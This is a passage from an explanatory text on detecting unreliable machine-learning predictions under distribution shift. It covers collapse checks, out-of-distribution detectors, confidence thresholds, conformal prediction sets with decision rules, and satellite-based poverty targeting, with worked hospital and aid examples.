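The cosine similarity is 1 when two responses have the same pattern across genes, whatever their size. The distance ranked predictions by accuracy almost as well as the distance based on measured responses, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.88. The 10% of predictions with the smallest distances were about twice as accurate as average.

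The researchers suggest accepting a prediction if its distance is at most about 0.10. In liver cells, this rule accepted the prediction for RPL6, a gene whose relatives in the training data produce similar responses. It rejected the prediction for SNAPC5, whose response was unlike any in training. When the threshold was chosen without using one cell type or encoder, it worked about as well on that cell type or encoder.

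The rule can still accept a wrong prediction that closely resembles some training response. It was also less reliable when the researchers removed a whole family of related genes from training, which is a better test of unfamiliar inputs. In that test, greater distance was associated with lower accuracy in nine of twelve combinations of encoder and cell type. In the other three, greater distance was associated with higher accuracy, but too weakly to distinguish from zero.

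A gene may still be important when the prediction for it is rejected. If a lab tested only genes with accepted predictions, it would mostly study responses similar to those it already knew. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore suggest perturbations with large distances as candidates for the next experiment.

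## Detecting uninformative predictions

Like the distance rule from cell biology, checks for collapsed outputs can work without labels. They use a batch of recent predictions, such as those for one scanner's X-rays from the past week, because a single prediction of 30% could be a collapsed output or an accurate estimate for a borderline patient.

### Checking a batch without labels

Kang and colleagues observed that as inputs become less familiar, predictions become more alike and move toward the optimal constant solution (OCS). A hospital can monitor both changes without knowing which patients have pneumonia. For each batch, it calculates the standard deviation of the predictions and their average KL divergence from the OCS, then compares both figures with their validation values.

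Suppose 30% of the patients in the training data had pneumonia, so the OCS is 30%. The table compares the validation set with two later batches.

| Batch | Predictions | Standard deviation | Average divergence from the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 86% for three patients in ten, 6% for the rest | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| New scanner | 37% for three patients in ten, 27% for the rest | 0.05 | 0.005 |
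| Screening clinic | 86% for one patient in fifty, 6% for the rest | 0.11 | 0.19 |

On the new scanner, both figures have fallen almost to zero, which suggests collapse. At the screening clinic, the standard deviation has fallen by 70%, but only because nearly everyone there is healthy. Kang and colleagues' observation about similar predictions depends on the mix of outcomes staying about the same, so a batch of patients who really are alike can raise a false alarm. The divergence helps tell this case from collapse, since the clinic's predictions cluster at 6% and not at 30%.

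The divergence can't rule out every false alarm. If a specialist sends the hospital only borderline patients, each with a true risk of about 30%, accurate predictions will look like collapsed ones. A network can also collapse to a constant other than the OCS, and its predictions would then resemble the screening clinic's.

For calibrated predictions, the average divergence also measures how useful they are. If a patient's true risk is p and the OCS is π, predicting p instead of π improves the expected log loss (the cross-entropy) by

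p × log(p/π) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − π)]

which is the KL divergence. The validation figure of 0.33 is therefore the improvement the hospital should expect over always predicting 30%. For a network trained with squared error, the variance of the predictions plays the same role.

To set an alarm level, the hospital can draw many random batches of the usual size from its validation predictions and find the standard deviation that only 1% of the batches fall below. With one check a day, this gives three or four false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Checking each scanner separately makes a collapse easier to detect, because if a tenth of the predictions in a mixed batch collapse to 30%, the batch's standard deviation falls only from 0.37 to 0.35.

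In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free scores on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how closely each score's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy. A score that combines confidence with the variety of predicted classes had a rank correlation of 0.93 on artificially corrupted CIFAR10 images, 0.63 on tissue images from other hospitals and 0.33 on a difficult subgroup of chest X-rays. The change in average confidence did worse on all three, with correlations of 0.88, −0.51 and −0.75. This is indirect evidence, because ranking many models on one dataset is a different task from noticing that one model has deteriorated.

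One result looks like the false alarm from a uniform batch. When models had to recognize blond hair in a test set of mostly blond men, a score that compares the predicted classes with the class frequencies at validation had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy. This is probably partly because a model that correctly labeled nearly everyone blond would get a poor score. Yu and colleagues suggest another cause, that models had learned to associate blond hair with women and were confidently wrong about the men.

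### What a few labels add

Suppose the hospital obtains diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen patients, 30 of whom have pneumonia. The network had predicted a higher probability of pneumonia for 30 of the 100 and a lower one for the other 70. The table shows three possible results. AUC is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia received a higher prediction than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates.

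| | Muted | Collapsed | Falsely confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 37% and 27% | 37% and 27% | 86% and 6% |
| Pneumonia among the 30 with the higher prediction | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Pneumonia among the 70 with the lower prediction | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Log loss | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 26 | 4 | 34 |

The best constant prediction for these patients is 30%, which has a log loss of 0.61. Only the muted predictions have a lower loss. Without labels, the hospital couldn't distinguish the muted predictions from the collapsed ones, because they are identical.

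Calibration alone would be misleading here because the collapsed predictions have a much smaller calibration error than the muted ones. The hospital should report a separate measure of discrimination, such as AUC. Poor calibration can often be repaired when discrimination is good. For example, replacing the muted predictions of 37% and 27% with the observed rates of 80% and 9% would reduce their log loss to 0.35.

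The falsely confident predictions would pass both label-free checks because they have the same distribution as the predictions at validation. Their divergence from the OCS implies a log loss 0.33 lower than the constant's, but their actual log loss is 0.44 higher.

A hundred labels are enough to detect large differences like these. The AUC of a useless model with two prediction levels would have a standard error of about 0.05 when estimated from 100 labels and 0.16 when estimated from ten. The labeled patients must be a random sample, not just those who received follow-up tests.

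### Detectors for individual cases

Batch checks can't show which patients' predictions to doubt. The simplest detector for single cases is softmax confidence, the highest probability the network assigns to any class. Low confidence can reveal a collapsed output if no class dominated the training data, but this detector misses overconfident outputs because their softmax confidence is high.

Feature-distance detectors compare an input's features φ, usually from the layer before the output, with those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

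the minimum over classes c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ describes how features vary within classes. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first but 25 along the second. This can expose an overconfident prediction, unless the unfamiliar input has features like those of a familiar class. It can also expose a collapsed one if the features have moved away from the class averages.

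An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and disagreement among their predictions suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. But networks trained on the same labels have the same optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes average training loss. If they all collapse to an OCS of 30%, their predictions won't disagree, so a user should also check how uncertain the average prediction is. Overconfident networks can also agree. In one experiment by Rocha and colleagues, an ensemble's disagreement at unfamiliar distances was only 9% of its error, because all its ReLU networks extrapolated in the same direction.

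| Detector | Collapsed output | Overconfident output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Visible if no class dominated training | Not visible |
| Feature distance | Visible if features moved away from the class averages | Visible unless features resemble a familiar class |
| Ensemble disagreement | Not visible if all networks reach the same constant | Visible if the networks make different errors |

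### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Researchers often judge these detectors by how well they separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't do this reliably. Uncertainty measures how ambiguous the choice among familiar labels is, and feature distance measures whether the input produced unusual features, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

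In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues then examined four networks trained on ImageNet. Even a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features couldn't fully separate them on the harder test sets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it somewhat. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset could make detection worse on another, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of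 unfamiliar input to expect.

Networks can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so networks are unsure about them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. In tests of 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

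Ensembles and some other methods measure doubt about the model itself. Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited familiar data, all plausible models would agree, leaving no such doubt to measure, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their test of a Bayesian final layer with three classes, detection got worse as training data increased.

Modeling the inputs directly doesn't solve the problem either. In the paper's example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. A model centered on a huge negative number fits the data terribly but reaches 0.92, because it flags higher values first and the unfamiliar values happen to be higher.

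Two common remedies only partly worked. Training a network to give equal probabilities to unusual images improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. Adding an "other" class worked when the new inputs resembled that class's training examples. For example, a network whose "other" class contained cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

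The best defense of practical detectors is that a decision-maker rarely needs to know whether an input is OOD, only whether the prediction is good enough to act on. In Li and colleagues' test, flagging a photograph with several correct labels counts against a detector, but a person may well want to review that photograph. An unfamiliar input that the network handles correctly does not need to be flagged. For example, in one of the paper's language tests, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another almost never flagged examples from SNLI, another dataset for the same task, but many of its answers there may have been correct. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends model uncertainty as the main detection method because it concerns the specific prediction.

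Good evidence supports this defense on familiar data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared confidence with a perturbation check, which alters each image slightly in six ways and measures how much the prediction changes. Confidence was better at finding errors in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUC was 0.057 higher, while the perturbation check needed 8 to 15 times as much computing. A collapsed network would also pass the perturbation check, since its output hardly changes with the input.

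The defense is weaker when something has corrupted the confidence score. Kalita and Singh also tested images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. The consistency check separated these from normal images with an AUC of 0.83, while confidence had an AUC of 0.37, so the altered images usually received higher confidence than the normal ones. The defense also doesn't cover new classes. If a network knows only cats and trucks, every label it gives a dog is wrong, so accepting 60% of such images is a failure regardless of what the detector was meant to detect.

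### When dropping doubtful cases stops helping

If a model's less confident predictions are still more often wrong under distribution shift, discarding them should raise accuracy on the rest. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this on 300 questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. With up to 18 frames from each video, raising the confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the model still answered 63.7% of the questions. When Ortiz cut the videos to six frames, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence. But the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, with 53.7% of questions answered, so confidence remained somewhat useful for filtering out errors.

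The results were worse for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, which convert images into features. Half had been trained on satellite or aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features for four datasets, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% with moderate cloud and 15% with the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident.

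The benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank toward zero as the corruption grew. It turned slightly negative for three satellite encoders under sensor noise and for a baseline of random features under cloud. In those cases, the discarded predictions were correct more often than the ones the system kept.

Some of this decline was unavoidable. At 84% accuracy, discarding only errors would raise accuracy to 93%, but at 15% the same step would raise it only to 17%. Lehmann and colleagues also report a measure that accounts for this limit by comparing the confidence ranking with a perfect one at every level of coverage. The shortfall from the perfect ranking grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 with moderate cloud, so the ranking itself had become worse.

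Temperature scaling on clean data didn't reduce the overconfidence. With moderate cloud, the satellite encoders' average calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest using features instead of confidence to decide when to abstain, but didn't test this. About 10% of the test predictions were wrong with more than 90% confidence even though the features had moved more than usual, so such a method might catch some of these errors. But the researchers measured that movement against the clean version of the same image, which a user wouldn't have. The satellite encoders' features also kept more of their structure under corruption than those of encoders trained on everyday photographs, which could make corrupted satellite images harder to flag.

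### Engineering predictions under graded shift

For models that predict quantities, a prediction interval serves as a confidence score. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) compared twelve ways of producing 95% intervals on seven datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and engine life. The methods included Bayesian networks, ensembles, tree-based models and conformal methods, which widen intervals according to errors on held-out data.

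The researchers tested each method on familiar data, on a mild shift that overlapped the training data, and on a severe shift. For five datasets, the severe shift put one input entirely outside its training range, such as concrete older than any in training. For the other two, it was a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table shows how often the intervals from seven of the methods contained the true value, averaged over the datasets.

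| Method | Familiar | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width under severe shift, relative to the range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Split conformal (trees) | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Quantile forest (trees) | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
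| Weighted conformal (trees) | 96% | 95% | 88% of answered cases | 0.36 |

The weighted conformal method did best partly because it made no prediction for 85% of the severe cases. Lawal and colleagues found that none of the eleven methods that always made a prediction was consistently best under severe shift. Tuning didn't help, because improvements on validation data barely correlated (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

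The tree-based models, trained to predict the heating needs of buildings with up to 25% glazing, partly collapsed on buildings with 40%. Two of them predicted an average of 22.8 units, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Only 2% to 4% of the tree-based models' prediction intervals contained the true value. A check on the spread of predictions could miss this collapse because the predictions still varied with the buildings' other features, but checking whether glazing is within the training range would flag every case.

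The Gaussian process sometimes failed in the opposite way, by producing intervals too wide to be useful for a decision. With its default settings, its intervals on a ship turbine dataset contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but their width had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error. An engineer could therefore have used the width to decide which predictions to check first. For the split conformal method, whose intervals all have the same width, the correlation was about zero.

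If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no check on the inputs can detect it. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter air-quality data lay outside the training range. Yet from December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time. Across all methods and datasets, this coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend watching for larger errors as soon as a few new measurements arrive.

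### Distant cases that a rule can answer

An input can also be far from the training data even though the data already determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues demonstrated this with the function sin(x² + y²). They trained networks on points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and tested them on points between 2.2 and 4 units away.

The sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is within the training range of 1 to 4.84. Anyone who knows that the function repeats can therefore read the answer from the training data. At a distance of 2.5, x² + y² is 6.25, which has no match in that range, so the answer can't be found this way even though the point is closer to the training data.

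The training data determined the correct answers for 56.3% of the test points. On average, these points were farther from the training data than the others (1.16 versus 0.82 units), and the predictions of an ensemble of six networks disagreed more on them (0.78 versus 0.57). A detector based on either score would therefore tend to reject these points first, even though a search over mathematical formulas found the correct rule, which predicted their answers almost exactly.

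Rocha and colleagues conclude that a detector added to a fitted network can't identify the points where the data determine the answer. That is a fair conclusion about the data, but rejecting those points was still the right decision for anyone relying on the networks. The networks' average error on them was 4.43, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero would have been far better. The formula search had an advantage because its list of operations included the sine function. Without it, the best formulas fitted the training data far less well.

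### Which alarm should change the action

No single signal covers both failures, so a developer needs to monitor several.

| Signal | Possible causes | Change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions become alike and close to the OCS | Collapse, or a batch of borderline or very common cases | If the fallback action could be unsafe |
| Predictions become alike but not close to the OCS | A uniform batch, or collapse to another constant | Check some labels first, unless errors could be severe |
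| An input leaves its training range | Extrapolation | Yes, unless tests support the model there |
| Feature distance rises but confidence doesn't fall | Overconfidence, or a harmless change | If errors cost much more than a review |
| Loss on random labeled cases is worse than the best constant's | Collapse, false confidence or severe miscalibration | Yes |
| Discrimination is good but calibration is poor | Muted or exaggerated predictions | Keep the ranking and recalibrate |

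The right response to an alarm for collapse depends on the losses. In the earlier pneumonia decision, these were 100 for a missed case, 10 for treatment and 3 for a further test. On the new scanner, testing is the best choice whether the prediction is 37% or 27%, so an alarm would change nothing unless fewer than about 3% or more than 70% of these patients might have pneumonia. At a hospital whose fallback is to send everyone home, the same alarm should lead to testing unless there is good evidence that the disease is still rare.

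An alarm for false confidence is more urgent when the first hospital's predictions are the usual 86% and 6%. Doctors treat the patients with the higher prediction immediately and test the rest. The average loss is 5.52 if the predictions are accurate and 7.20 if they contain no information. Testing everyone has an average loss of 6 in either case. Switching to testing everyone therefore raises the average loss by 0.48 after a false alarm and lowers it by 1.20 after a correct one. The hospital should switch if the probability that the predictions contain no information is above about 29%.

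## Thresholds, prediction sets and deferral

A hospital that doubts some of its network's predictions still has to decide what to do with each patient. A confidence threshold lowers the loss only if predictions with higher confidence are more likely to be correct, and distribution shift can make this untrue.

### When a threshold helps

Raising a threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 drops the cases with confidence between those values. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises only if the dropped cases were less accurate than the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* states this as a condition called "no inversion zones". For any two confidence levels a < b,

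accuracy when a ≤ confidence < b is no higher than accuracy when confidence ≥ b

The paper proves that accuracy on answered cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if this condition holds. This follows because accuracy above a threshold *a* is a weighted average of the two accuracies in the condition. The result is mainly useful as a check that developers can run on held-out data.

The paper reports this check for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies and the earlier payoffs of +1, −4 and 0.

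| Confidence | Stays | Accuracy | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% | −2.8 |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% | −2.2 |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% | 0.3 |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% | 0.7 |

A higher threshold always gives higher accuracy, but not always a better score. Answering every case averages −2.26 points per stay. A threshold of 0.65 raises the average to 0.03, but raising the threshold further to 0.82 lowers the average to 0.02, because the system then abstains on 424 cases that were worth answering.

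The same paper found that thresholds worked less well when conditions changed over time. It tested predictions of film ratings, using the number of ratings in the training data to measure confidence. For users who were new to the system, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. In another test, where all the users' new ratings came later than the training data, dropping the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Someone who has rated hundreds of films may since have changed their taste, which the number of ratings doesn't reflect.

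Resetting the threshold using recent ratings didn't help. With 15% of predictions dropped, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 for the original rule and 1.027 for keeping every prediction. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better measure of confidence. When the researcher dropped the quarter of predictions with the most disagreement, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001.

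These differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset. But the explanation applies more widely, because moving a threshold can't correct a ranking that puts the wrong cases at the top.

### Building a prediction set

A system can also return a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or COVID-19", instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets from the outputs of any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version. To get 90% set coverage, a hospital would take these steps:

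1. Set aside some labeled cases that played no part in training, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the (n + 1)(1 − α)th smallest score, rounded up to a whole position.
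4. For a new patient, calculate this score for every possible diagnosis and include those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This 90% chance holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

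The 90% coverage is an average over patients, so coverage could be 95% for four-fifths of them and 70% for the rest. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly present average coverage as a guarantee for each individual. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a hospital gets will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

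A collapsed output can produce a full or an empty prediction set, depending on the number of diagnoses. Suppose the set includes every diagnosis for which one minus the predicted probability is at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%. With three equally common diagnoses, a collapsed output gives each about 33%, so the set contains all three. With ten, it gives each 10%, so the set is empty. Either result can serve as a signal to defer. An overconfident output that gives one diagnosis 97% produces a set containing only that diagnosis, which provides no such signal.

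### Choosing the best worst case

A prediction set contains no probabilities, so a doctor can't use it to calculate an expected loss. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, recommend a different rule for risk-averse decisions. For each action, find its lowest utility over the outcomes in the set, then choose the action for which this is highest:

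chosen action = the a that maximizes [the minimum of u(a, y) over all y in the set]

Simeone argues that this limits risk. If the true outcome is in the set, the utility can't be lower than the worst case in the set. With 90% coverage, the utility therefore reaches that level at least 90% of the time, which is a value-at-risk guarantee.

Kiyani and colleagues prove two stronger results for an agent who wants the highest utility it can guarantee with a given probability. If the agent knows only the sets and their coverage, no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee. Even an agent who knew all the true probabilities could do no better than to apply this rule to a suitable set. That set depends on the utilities, so the smallest set with 90% coverage may not be the best one.

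The following example uses part of a utility table from their paper, in which higher numbers are better.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a network gives a patient an 80% probability of having pneumonia, 14% of having COVID-19 and 6% of being healthy. With a cutoff of 0.85, the prediction set contains only pneumonia, so the rule chooses antibiotics. If the hospital wants 95% coverage and the cutoff rises to 0.90, the set also includes COVID-19. Antibiotics and quarantine now have a worst-case utility of 3, while further testing has a worst-case utility of 7, so the rule chooses testing.

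This caution has a price. If the network's probabilities are correct, antibiotics have an expected utility of 8.54 and testing has 6.96.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues found that a policy that maximized expected utility chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Their method, with 98% set coverage, reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. They built the utility table with AI's help, so the experiment shows how the methods differ but doesn't measure what a hospital would gain.

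The worst-case rule takes no account of outcomes outside the set, however severe they are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule for people who care about expected loss. It chooses the action with the lowest value of

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. In the earlier pneumonia decision, the losses were 100 for a missed case, 10 for treatment and 3 for a test, plus 10 if the test finds the disease. Suppose the set contains only "healthy" and α is 10%. The worst-case rule sends the patient home, because the loss inside the set is zero. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 10 for sending the patient home, 10 for treatment and 4 for the test, so it chooses the test. The formula assumes that the coverage holds for each patient, which conformal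 prediction doesn't guarantee.

### When 90% coverage becomes 70%

All these guarantees depend on set coverage, which can fall after a shift. Suppose 90% of a hospital's calibration patients are of a familiar type and 10% are unusual. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the familiar patients and 45% of the unusual ones, which gives the promised 90% overall. At a new hospital, half the patients are unusual. Even if nothing else has changed, coverage there is

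0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%

The prediction sets could now miss the correct answer for up to 30% of patients instead of 10%. The sets look the same as before, so doctors would see no sign of the problem.

Under covariate shift, reweighting can restore the coverage. Hullman and colleagues cite several such methods, including one that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. The basic idea is to give each calibration case the weight

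w(x) = how common such inputs are at the new site / how common they were in calibration

In this example, each familiar patient has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each unusual patient a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The hospital then raises the cutoff until 90% of the total weight is at or below it. This might cover 99% of familiar patients and 81% of unusual ones, which again averages 90%. The sets become larger, and their accuracy depends heavily on the few unusual patients in the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration patients, the weighted sample is about as informative as 360 equally weighted patients.

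Reweighting fails when the calibration data contain almost no similar cases. Suppose half the new hospital's patients are children, but only 2 of the 1,000 calibration patients were. Each of those two gets a weight of 250. The method must also count the new patient, whose true score is unknown, and it allows for that score to be arbitrarily high. A new child therefore accounts for 250 of a total weight of about 1,250, or 20%. That is more than the 10% the method allows above the cutoff, so the set has to include every diagnosis. Such a set accurately reflects the lack of data but doesn't help with the decision, much like the weighted method's many refusals in the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues.

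If the calibration data contain no children, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. An algorithm that estimates weights from data may still return finite numbers, and the resulting prediction sets would look normal. But no weighting of adults can show how well the network works on children. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

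### Wealth maps with error limits

For aid, it matters a great deal whether a model is reliable in a particular place, not just accurate on average. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a network on satellite images of about 68,000 neighborhoods in 38 African countries. Like the earlier poverty maps, it predicts the 100-point International Wealth Index. Its R² was 0.75, near the top of the 0.56–0.76 range in eight recent studies.

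The network also predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles of each neighborhood's possible wealth, which form a 90% interval. Before correction, these intervals contained the true value only 79.5% of the time. The researchers measured how far the true values fell outside the intervals in calibration neighborhoods, then widened every interval by the same margin, which raised coverage to 90.0%.

The median interval was then 28.7 points wide. Centered on the average neighborhood, it would run from 18.1 to 46.8, a range that contains about 40% of the neighborhoods in the data. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. An interval this wide can occur even with a high R². At an R² of 0.75, the errors have half the standard deviation of wealth, so a 90% interval is about 1.6 standard deviations of wealth wide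 if the errors are normally distributed.

An aid agency often needs to know only whether a neighborhood is below a poverty line. Conformalized Thresholding, a method by Pettersson and colleagues, classifies a neighborhood if its whole interval lies on one side of the line, and otherwise returns "indeterminate". To limit the share of poor neighborhoods that it places above the line, it adjusts the lower end of the interval using only calibration neighborhoods that are below the line. It then adjusts the upper end using calibration neighborhoods that are above the line but were not classified as such after the first adjustment. The table shows the results for a poverty line of 20 and a limit of 5% on each type of error.

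| Method | Poor neighborhoods placed above the line | Other neighborhoods placed below it | Neighborhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Network's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized Thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Conformalized Thresholding classified twice as many neighborhoods as ordinary conformal intervals because it used the whole error allowance. About 7% of its classifications were wrong, which is above the 5% limits because those are measured against all poor or all other neighborhoods, including the indeterminate ones.

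A second procedure, SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), decides where to send aid and where to conduct a survey first. The agency begins by choosing the largest share of eligible neighborhoods it is willing to leave out. SAFE excludes neighborhoods that are very likely to be above the line, subject to that limit. It sends aid directly to those that are very likely to be below the line, and the agency surveys the rest. To decide how sure it must be before sending aid without a survey, SAFE tries 101 settings and picks the one with the highest estimated value of

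(budget − total survey costs) / number of neighborhoods that receive aid

Suppose a country has 1,000 neighborhoods, of which 250 are eligible. The budget is $100,000, a survey costs $100, and the agency will accept leaving out 5% of eligible neighborhoods. SAFE might exclude 500 neighborhoods, 12 of them eligible, and send aid directly to 150, of which 120 are eligible. It would then survey the other 350 and find that 118 are eligible.

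| Strategy | Surveys | Neighborhoods that receive aid | Aid for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to everyone except a random 5% | 0 | 950 | $105 |
| Survey everyone except a random 5% | 950 | 238 | $21 |
| SAFE | 350 | 268 | $243 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 238 | $420 |

Pettersson and colleagues simulated SAFE in 17 countries, using networks trained only on other countries. In each country, the poorest quarter of neighborhoods was eligible for aid. They varied the acceptable exclusion rate from 0 to 30%. At every rate, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than giving to everyone, surveying everyone or using ordinary conformal intervals. As the acceptable rate rose, SAFE's result approached the one achieved with perfect knowledge. On a map made with a 5% limit, SAFE mostly assigned direct aid to poor rural areas, no aid to dense city centers and surveys to many smaller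 cities.

The size of the advantage depends on survey prices. The simulations set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighborhood, so a full survey would leave nothing for aid. If a survey cost $20 in the example above, surveying 95% of neighborhoods would leave $340 for each recipient, almost as much as the $347 from SAFE.

Even when a country is kept out of the network's training, the error limit holds only if the calibration neighborhoods are exchangeable with those where the agency will act. Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend a small, recent survey in each region, which the agency should repeat as conditions change. The limit is also an average, so SAFE could leave out far more than 5% of eligible neighborhoods in a particular minority region.

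### Certified thresholds for language models

A developer can also use labeled cases to limit the error rate among answered questions. The observed rate could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper limit on the true rate. If a model gets 10 of 100 answered calibration questions wrong, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 16%. A threshold is certified if this upper limit is below the target.

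The requirement is hard to meet. Shen used 200 calibration questions for each of 22 combinations of a small language model and a task. Only three combinations had a certifiable threshold at a target error rate of 20%, and none did at 10%. These certificates also assume no shift.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and the larger Qwen3-4B, under distribution shift. The models chose among fixed options, such as the topic of a customer's message. The shifts included new subjects, different class frequencies, requests that matched no option, and reworded or reordered options. SHIFT-JEV estimates the risk of an error from several signals, including the number of options and the gap in probability between the two most likely ones. For unfamiliar inputs, it uses the stricter of two certified thresholds.

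The table shows the results for a target error rate of 10%. Each rule was tested 27 times, once for each combination of nine shifted datasets and three training runs.

| Rule | Small model: answered | Small model: errors | Small model: tests over target | Large model: answered | Large model: errors | Large model: tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
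| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
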